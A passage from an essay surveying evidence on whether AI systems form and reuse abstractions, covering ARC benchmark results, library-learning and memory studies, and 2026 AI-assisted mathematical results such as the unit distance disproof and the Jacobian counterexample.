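| NVARC's model | Better use of the four chips | 31.7% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Training on its own correct reasoning, and a better answering procedure | 26.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no time limit | Reasoning effort raised from low to extra high | 22.8% | 42.4% |

Most of the gain in the third row came from the answering procedure. It gave every puzzle one long attempt before giving any puzzle a second, and checked a written program against the examples. In the last row, which ARC Prize measured, only the model's effort setting changed, and the extra reasoning time nearly doubled the score.

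Nguyen and Trinh also generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules, each of which behaved differently from the rest. None of the NVARC models they trained on synthetic puzzles did better than the one trained on real tasks. By contrast, *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) reports that synthetic data raised its score from 28.5% to 36.0% with two answers per puzzle. That data consisted of new examples made to match the real ARC-AGI-2 training tasks, whereas Nguyen and Trinh's puzzles looked quite different from real ones. The answer had the same shape as the input in only 10% of their synthetic puzzles, compared with 70% in ARC-AGI-2.

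The gain in *Structured Sparse Memory* also disappeared when the model gave 1,000 answers per puzzle. It scored 46.4% without the matched data and 46.0% with it. The data apparently made right answers more likely on puzzles the model could already solve given enough tries, but did not help it solve new ones, much as Yue and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

Case and Danger tried the opposite approach with AlexNot, which contains no neural network. It searches for the program that best compresses a puzzle, using hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. It solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard. Nguyen and Trinh reported an average of 29.0% for NVARC's released model, and repeated runs of the same setup typically varied by about two points, so the improvement may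 be partly luck. AlexNot finds compact rules, but it builds them from basic ideas that people supplied.

Yi-Chia Chen's winning ARC Prize entry of 2026 scored 91.25% using open-source AI, according to the team's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Chen developed it with support from Simon Frieder's Fields Model Initiative in Vienna, and they have published a paper and their code. The result shows that a system can infer rules from a few examples without a huge commercial model, but we can't tell from the score whether the system built reusable abstractions.

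The leading entries for ARC-AGI-3's interactive games suggest that elaborate mechanisms do not help much. Tufa Labs won the first round in June with a small language model that writes and runs Python as it plays. ARC Prize reports that hand-crafted tools made this system worse, and that the team credits its gains to better base models and the ability to see images. The third-placed entry had a component for comparing candidate moves, but its best run had all such extras switched off. Tufa Labs also won the final contest. Faisal reports that the first prize for papers went to Alexis Fox and co-authors, whose system lets a model use code to search a full record of its own play, though the model still has to infer rules from the events recorded there.

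On ARC, general models with more reasoning time have done better than systems with an explicit mechanism for abstraction, so a high score doesn't require a separate component for forming abstractions. The general models may still form abstractions as they solve the puzzles, since GPT-6 Astra made up its own notation while it played. A library can also reduce computation, as Pang's may have done.

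### Libraries with little reuse

A system can have a growing library and higher scores even if the library contributes nothing. In *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), Ian Berlot-Attwell and colleagues checked for this in two systems for mathematics.

LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs that a computer can check. One part tries to prove theorems with the help of stored lemmas, which are small results that a longer proof can call on. Another part keeps rewriting the lemmas to make them more general. TroVE writes Python programs for word problems. It generates 15 solutions to each problem:

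- five that ignore the library;
- five that create a new function for the library;
- five that use a function already in the library.

It then chooses the best solution, mainly by majority vote. Both systems had reported higher accuracy than their baselines, and their developers credited reuse.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that the systems almost never reused what they stored. In further tests, the gains seemed to come mainly from correcting mistakes and voting among several answers. In 2025, Tobias Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave TroVE and a plain model the same amount of computation, and TroVE's advantage shrank to about one percentage point.

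The follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), looked more closely at LEGO-Prover, whose developers had argued that a lemma could help as an example to adapt even if no proof used it directly. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore checked whether material from each lemma turned up in at least two solutions. This was no more likely for lemmas that LEGO-Prover had retrieved for the model than for lemmas it had not. The lemmas seemed too specific to help with a second problem. LEGO-Prover's advantage also disappeared once the researchers accounted for the extra computation it used.

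This is the best evidence against using a library's size to measure learning, but it comes from two systems built on older models and tested on competition problems that have little in common. Reuse should be more frequent where tasks share parts, as they often do in programming and robotics.

In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), eight models received a programming task, an established software library and an instruction to use it, but in 24% of the trials the model never opened the library. More capable models used the library more, so some of the failures that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found may be due to the less capable models available at the time.

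### Notes, programs and weights

A system can carry lessons from one task to the next as written notes, stored programs or changed weights. ArcMemo, by Matthew Ho and colleagues (2025), uses notes. A language model writes down general concepts after solving ARC puzzles, and is given the ones that seem relevant when it works on later puzzles. Ho and colleagues reported a relative gain of 7.5% over the same model without a memory. The gain is modest, but abstract concepts did better than the other kinds of notes they compared, which is some evidence that the form of a memory matters.

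Systems that use test-time training on ARC usually discard their weight updates after each puzzle. SEAL (2025), by Adam Zweiger and colleagues, trains a model to choose its own practice data and training settings for such updates. On a small set of easy ARC puzzles, this raised the success rate from 20% to 72.5%. But when Zweiger and colleagues updated the model repeatedly on facts from text, it gradually forgot what it had learned earlier.

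*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compares all three kinds of memory. The system attempts 25 ARC tasks over 200 rounds. Each task comes back several times with a new grid, so the system can reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer. It can ask for worked examples or submit an answer. It loses one point for each example or wrong answer and 16 for failing to solve the task.

After the last round, the researchers freeze the system and test it on new grids from the 25 tasks and on 100 unseen tasks. They compare the resources it uses with those used by an identical system whose memory they wipe before each puzzle.

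| Model and what it kept | Cost saved on familiar tasks | Cost saved on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, the worked examples | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a tested program for each task | 65% | 3% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, notes and programs, with expert advice | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, weights trained to imitate GLM | 57% | 29% |

Only the last row shows a clear saving on new tasks. The 3% and 7% could be due to chance. Stored programs worked very well when the same task returned, but a program for one task rarely solves another. The software that generates these tasks builds all its rules from the same 160 functions, so a system that extracted those shared parts, as DreamCoder tries to do, could have reused them to do better on the new tasks.

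Some of the failures had practical causes. GLM had trouble retrieving abstractions rather than forming them. It wrote a rule for every task, but its harness supplied only six notes at a time and selected them before the next task was known. Those notes included the right rule on only 40 of 154 returns.

Qwen, in the last row, learned from a teacher, by imitating a stronger model that had expert advice. Part of its gain came from learning to use the harness, since untrained Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new tasks in the harness and 31 in a simpler setup. But it also learned something about solving ARC puzzles, since the trained version solved 47 to 52 tasks, while untrained Qwen solved only 22 to 33 when given the expert advice. The researchers' attempts to train the weights without a teacher failed.

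### Whether the stock keeps growing

No one has yet shown a system that keeps adding useful abstractions over long use. In Lenton and colleagues' test, training on 50 tasks instead of 25 raised the saving on new tasks from 29% to 40%, but training on 100 tasks gave 39%. They also cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which a model kept rewriting its memory over a stream of ARC-style puzzles. The memory helped at first but then became less useful.

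*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of skill libraries, explains why most other evidence is inconclusive. It distinguishes between adapting within a task, transferring a skill to another task, and continuing to acquire skills. Tests of a finished library don't measure whether a system keeps acquiring skills, and they often leave out the resources needed to build the library.

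The most encouraging results come from robotics. In *SEAR* (2026), language models write programs that control robots and pass their skills and notes on to later tasks. Claude Opus reused 202 skills a total of 660 times over the first half of one series of tasks. Most of these skills were practical routines, such as ways of gripping an object. For another model, Kimi-k3, inheriting a skill library lowered the score by 26 points in the first seven steps but raised it by 24 to 35 points from step 28 on.

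The benefit may have grown because the library kept improving, or because the later tasks were harder for Kimi-k3, since a library helps most on tasks that a model can't do alone. The notes spread along with the programs, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Final programs used only 16% to 21% of the available skills, and each line of inheritance had replaced about a hundred skills with newer versions.

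*LAGO* (2026) describes another system that stores procedures for later tasks. In a run of 150 tasks, about 84% of the procedures it used came from its library. The library began with 123 procedures, shrank to about 80 when the system removed duplicates, and then grew only to 86. It may already have contained nearly everything those tasks needed, or the system may have been poor at recognising when it needed something new. The reuse rate can't distinguish these explanations, because it measures how often the system retrieved a procedure, not whether the procedure helped.

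## Case reports from mathematics and science

Mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems. If a list is right, a model that solves a problem on it can't have copied a published solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers with solutions that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list of Erdős problems, didn't know about.

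In 2026 AI systems solved open problems, including some of the most famous. But the proof of a new theorem can consist entirely of known ideas combined in a new way. To judge how novel a proof is, specialists have to work out which ideas it uses and where they came from, and they have published that analysis for only a few of the results.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2*n*. Erdős did better by picking a longer distance that occurs in many directions, then shrinking the grid until that distance was one unit. In a large grid, a point has eight others at distance √5 (one step across and two up, two across and one up, and so on), 16 at distance √65 and 32 at distance √1105. The numbers under the square roots are 5, 5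 × 13 and 5 × 13 × 17, and each extra prime doubles the number of directions.

But the grid has to be big enough to contain the longer distance, and the suitable primes get larger, so each doubling requires more points than the last. The number of pairs therefore grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, which would rule out growth like *n*^1.01. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture.

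Grid points correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Adding √3 to this system gives numbers of the form *a* + *bi* + *c*√3 + *di*√3, which take four whole numbers to specify instead of two. That count is the degree of the system. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), compares the old and new constructions with a rough calculation. If the degree is *D* and the chosen distance uses *t* primes of about size *T*, the construction needs about *n* = *T*^(*Dt*/2) points, and each of them has about 2^(*Dt*/2) others at that distance. The number of pairs is then about

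*n* × 2^(*Dt*/2) = *n*^(1 + log 2 ÷ log *T*).

Erdős kept the degree at two, so he could add points only by using more primes. The number of primes of any given size is limited, so *T* has to grow, and the exponent falls towards 1. It is about 1.15 when the primes are near 100 and 1.05 when they are near a million. The OpenAI model kept the primes fixed and let the degree grow, so *T* and the exponent stay the same however many points there are.

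The full proof is harder because numbers in high-degree systems may factor into primes in more than one way, and the model needed systems in which this causes little difficulty. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, presents a version of the proof in which the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Tao reports that later work raised this excess to about 0.036.

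### How much of the idea was new

Alon and eight other mathematicians studied the proof and trace most of its ingredients to earlier work. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s how to build suitable systems of ever higher degree, and since the 1980s they have used them to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. The group describes the growing degree as a new ingredient in this problem. Will Sawin, one of the nine, says people overlooked it because Erdős's method gives essentially the same result in any fixed system, whatever its degree, so they had no obvious reason to try a series of systems. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had thought of letting the degree increase when he looked for a counterexample, but considered it a frightening approach that often fails.

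Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT who worked on the orbit experiments described earlier, calls the disproof a real conceptual advance. According to 张, Mullainathan thinks the model introduced some small new abstractions and did not rely on brute-force search. But he adds that the disproof combined ideas already in the literature and was not a leap like Einstein's.

Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, suggests measuring such things by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct a proof. An expert can replace a hint of *k* bits by trying all 2^*k* possibilities, so Gowers's measure is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, where *t* is the time the expert needs to finish the proof. A ten-bit hint adds about a thousand to the score, and a twenty-bit hint adds about a million.

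Gowers thinks a few short hints would help an expert a lot here: to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and then to let the degree grow while keeping the primes small. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem would have needed much longer hints, because it brought several surprising ideas into the field. The length of the hints is description length applied to discovery, since it counts only what an expert's existing abstractions don't already supply. But nobody has calculated it for a real proof, and Gowers says he is speculating wildly.

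In other comments, Arul Shankar credits current models with "original ingenious ideas", while Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one. Both could be right, since an idea can be ingenious even if people who know where to look could also find it. On the scale of novelty, the proof is mostly recombination, though the instruction "fix the primes and raise the degree" might count as a small invention if it proves useful elsewhere.

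### The method in other hands

It turned out to be useful elsewhere within weeks. Tao reports that a paper by Pohoata has since named the use of more primes "horizontal amplification" and the use of higher degree "vertical amplification". With the help of Anthropic's Mythos model, mathematicians also found a simpler construction in which the number of primes and the degree increase together. Tao can easily imagine that someone might have found this intermediate version first and then refined it into OpenAI's.

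The best example of reuse is a proof by human mathematicians. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) disproved another conjecture that goes back to Erdős. Evenly spaced numbers have few different sums of two members, and numbers in a constant ratio have few different products. For example, {1, 2, 3, 4} has seven sums and nine products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has ten sums and seven products. The conjecture was that any large set of *N* numbers has nearly *N*² sums or nearly *N*² products.

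Bloom and colleagues built sets in which both counts stay below *N*^(2 − *c*) for a tiny fixed *c*. They multiplied a block of numbers with few sums by a block with few products, inside number systems whose degree grows with the size of the set. They write that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to revisit such systems. Lemley and Chew (2026) then proved in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that sets built this way inside any one fixed system obey the conjecture, so the growing degree is essential.

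AI made one direct contribution to the proof, a short lemma that GPT-5.5 Pro suggested. It concerns units, which are integers of such a system whose reciprocals are also integers of the system. Each number has several versions, one for every way of placing the system on the number line, and the product of all versions of an integer is a whole number. For example, the unit 1 + √2 has two versions, about 2.414 and −0.414, whose product is −1. The lemma states that if every version of a unit *u* has a size between 0.618 and 1.618, then *u* is 1 or −1. If *u* were any other unit, every version of (*u* − 1/*u*)² would lie strictly between 0 and 1, and so would their product, but that product must be a whole number. The lemma replaced a more complicated result from the literature.

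Of all the results of 2026, vertical amplification is the clearest case of people adopting a method from an AI's proof. People, rather than the model, named the method and applied it to help with a second major problem. Coding theorists had already been letting the degree grow, as the method does, for forty years. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observes that the ideas behind the sum-product proof already existed and that the right combination was hard to find. The model's contribution seems to have been to show that a known technique is useful in a field where hardly anyone had tried it.

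### A map with unexplained numbers

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn several numbers into several others using polynomials. One such map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches small areas, is 1 everywhere, and a second polynomial map undoes it by sending (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*). The conjecture, as stated in Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), is that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant can be undone by another polynomial map.

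In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who later proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, announced a map of three variables that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

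Tao points out that the map is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Something must therefore have guided the search, but the map alone isn't enough to tell what it was. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but they could not explain the coefficients.

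A counterexample is a single case, whereas an abstraction covers many. If Fable used a new principle, it is in Fable's working, and others should be able to use it to build more maps of this kind. Until someone states such a principle, it is unclear where the result belongs on the scale.

Aschieri argues in *What is creativity?* that models resolved the unit distance problem, the Jacobian conjecture and one other problem without any general insight or new technique. This is plausible for the Jacobian map as it stands, but too strong for the unit distance proof, which gave Bloom and colleagues a reason to try high-degree systems on their own problem.

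### Proofs that people are still digesting

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a panel of switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list, where a typical rule is "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". With *n* switches there are 2^*n* possible settings. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that no method can solve every such problem in fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. If *c* were 0.1, a panel of 10,000 switches would take 2^1000 steps. A method whose running time grew like 2^√*n*, for example, would need only about 2^100 steps and would refute the hypothesis.

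In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that overcomes the barrier. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes an algorithm that counts exactly how many settings satisfy all the rules, rather than only finding one that does. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Anthropic's model produced an almost identical proof on the same day as OpenAI's.

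Two models reached the same argument independently, which suggests that existing knowledge pointed towards it. But Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so this doesn't rule out invention. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They evidently absorbed the main idea quickly, though that doesn't mean they already had it. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Russell Impagliazzo, who helped to propose the hypothesis, would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof.

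OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has the strongest expert testimony that a model invented something. In a unique game, every point of a network gets a colour, and every link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find, because choosing one point's colour determines its neighbours' colours, which determine their neighbours' colours in turn. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, telling games in which 99% of the rules can hold at once from games in which at most 1% can is as hard as any problem in a very large class.

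Proving this requires translating problems already known to be hard into unique games. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz considers the proof's construction completely new. She had worked on the conjecture for years, so she was well placed to recognise a standard method. But this is one person's early assessment, and a construction can be new as a whole even if all its parts are familiar. The case that this construction is an invention will be much stronger if other researchers use it on different problems.

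The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder still to judge. According to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, a Romanian news report, people may need years to understand the recent proofs fully. Michael Rubinstein, who checked the result, also confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after the first and is more than 200 times shorter. Some of the reduction may come from leaving routine steps to software, so it doesn't prove that someone found a compact new concept. But the short version is a good place to look for one. If most of the proof depends on a few of its lemmas, specialists can check whether anyone had used them before.

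In October an OpenAI model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal. He was responding to the strength of the result, and a theorem can be that important even if its proof contains no new concept.

### Records and reports built on old methods

Some of the year's results involved little novelty. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, which has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5. A standard rule produces further solutions from known ones, and the rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate nearly all the others. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches all relied on a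 technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so they are a case of transfer. They did not settle whether ranks have an upper limit.

Research outside mathematics has exposed more serious weaknesses. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

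Relying on a first attempt is nearly the opposite of how the model succeeded with unit distances, which Bloom credits partly to "superhuman levels of patience". Feedback may explain the difference. A model can often tell when a mathematical argument has failed, but a research report can be mediocre without containing any definite error. Epoch's models may have been able to produce better ideas but unable to recognise them, or they may have had no better ideas. To find out which, Epoch could ask each model for twenty proposals and have experts look for a good one among them.

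### What a success leaves out

People took part in several of these discoveries. Alpöge describes guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude overtook him near the end. The decisive concept in such a collaboration could have come from either side, and only a full record of the work would show which. The unit distance proof is clearer evidence of a model's own contribution, because OpenAI's model produced the mathematics in one go and people only improved the presentation.

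AI companies usually disclose little about the problems their models fail to solve. OpenAI disclosed more than usual with its release of 6 October, which contained 722 manuscripts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. For an earlier set of ten results, his *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that an OpenAI researcher said only that the company had tried other major problems without success. A panel of mathematicians that advises OpenAI has asked AI companies to publish how they select their tasks. Selection matters a great deal for estimating how often models invent concepts, but less for deciding whether a model can ever invent one, since one good case would be enough.

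Without controls, it's also unclear how much of a success is due to a better model. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* points out that a mathematician got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the unit distance result soon after the announcement. Two other public models also produced one of the ten later results when people asked them for it. But someone who knows that a conjecture is false already has Gowers's first hint, which helped a lot in this case because nearly everyone believed the conjecture.

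Outsiders also can't search the training data. After OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids, an academic suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Wood raises a related concern about the unit distance paper, which didn't properly cite closely related earlier ideas. Readers assume that a human author who omits a reference didn't know the work, but they can't assume this of a model, which has in some sense seen nearly all of the literature. The physicists and mathematicians who reviewed OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, also found that it gave too little credit to the human work it builds on.

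Even with complete records, people would need to agree on what counts as a new concept. One possible test, based on Aenugu's account of good abstractions, is whether the concept also saves work on later problems. Vertical amplification has begun to meet that standard, while the Jacobian map and the Riemann proof have yet to be tested. The test takes years because it depends on what other people do with an idea.

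### If old concepts are enough

If recombination explains all these results, that would count against the view that hard reasoning usually needs new concepts. Gowers had thought that the unit distance problem required a major new idea, but the solution took a known construction in an unexpected direction. If experts can be wrong about this for eighty years, the fact that a problem is famous and unsolved is weak evidence that solving it requires a new concept. It would then be more plausible that a system could reason generally by recombination alone.

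The problems that models have solved may not be typical, though. By one ranking, OpenAI's October release settled 90 of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics. The other 410 may include problems that require new concepts, or they may just require more effort, since each solution took an average of only three hours' worth of computing. The October attempt on the Riemann hypothesis produced only the partial result, but the hypothesis was resolved the next month.

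An open problem also comes with concepts supplied, since somebody has already stated it in existing terms and judged it worth solving. Daniel Litt, another of the nine commentators, notes that many mathematicians work on long programmes of research instead of separate problems, and he thinks a clever argument rarely solves a well-known problem without new theory. Group theory is an example of a new theory with wide effects. As Aenugu recounts, it arose after mathematicians had failed to find a general formula for equations of the fifth degree and turned to studying which rearrangements of the solutions leave the relations among them intact. It became a basic language for symmetry throughout mathematics and physics. No AI result that specialists have analysed has had a comparable effect, but group theory took decades to spread. Gowers expects AI to become good at building theories and formulating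 definitions before long.

The low cost of OpenAI's ten earlier results doesn't fit very well with Aenugu's view that large models make up for missing abstractions with computing power. The text the model generated to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's public rates for another model, or roughly $200 a problem. That figure excludes the problems the model failed to solve, where lacking the right concept would cost the most.
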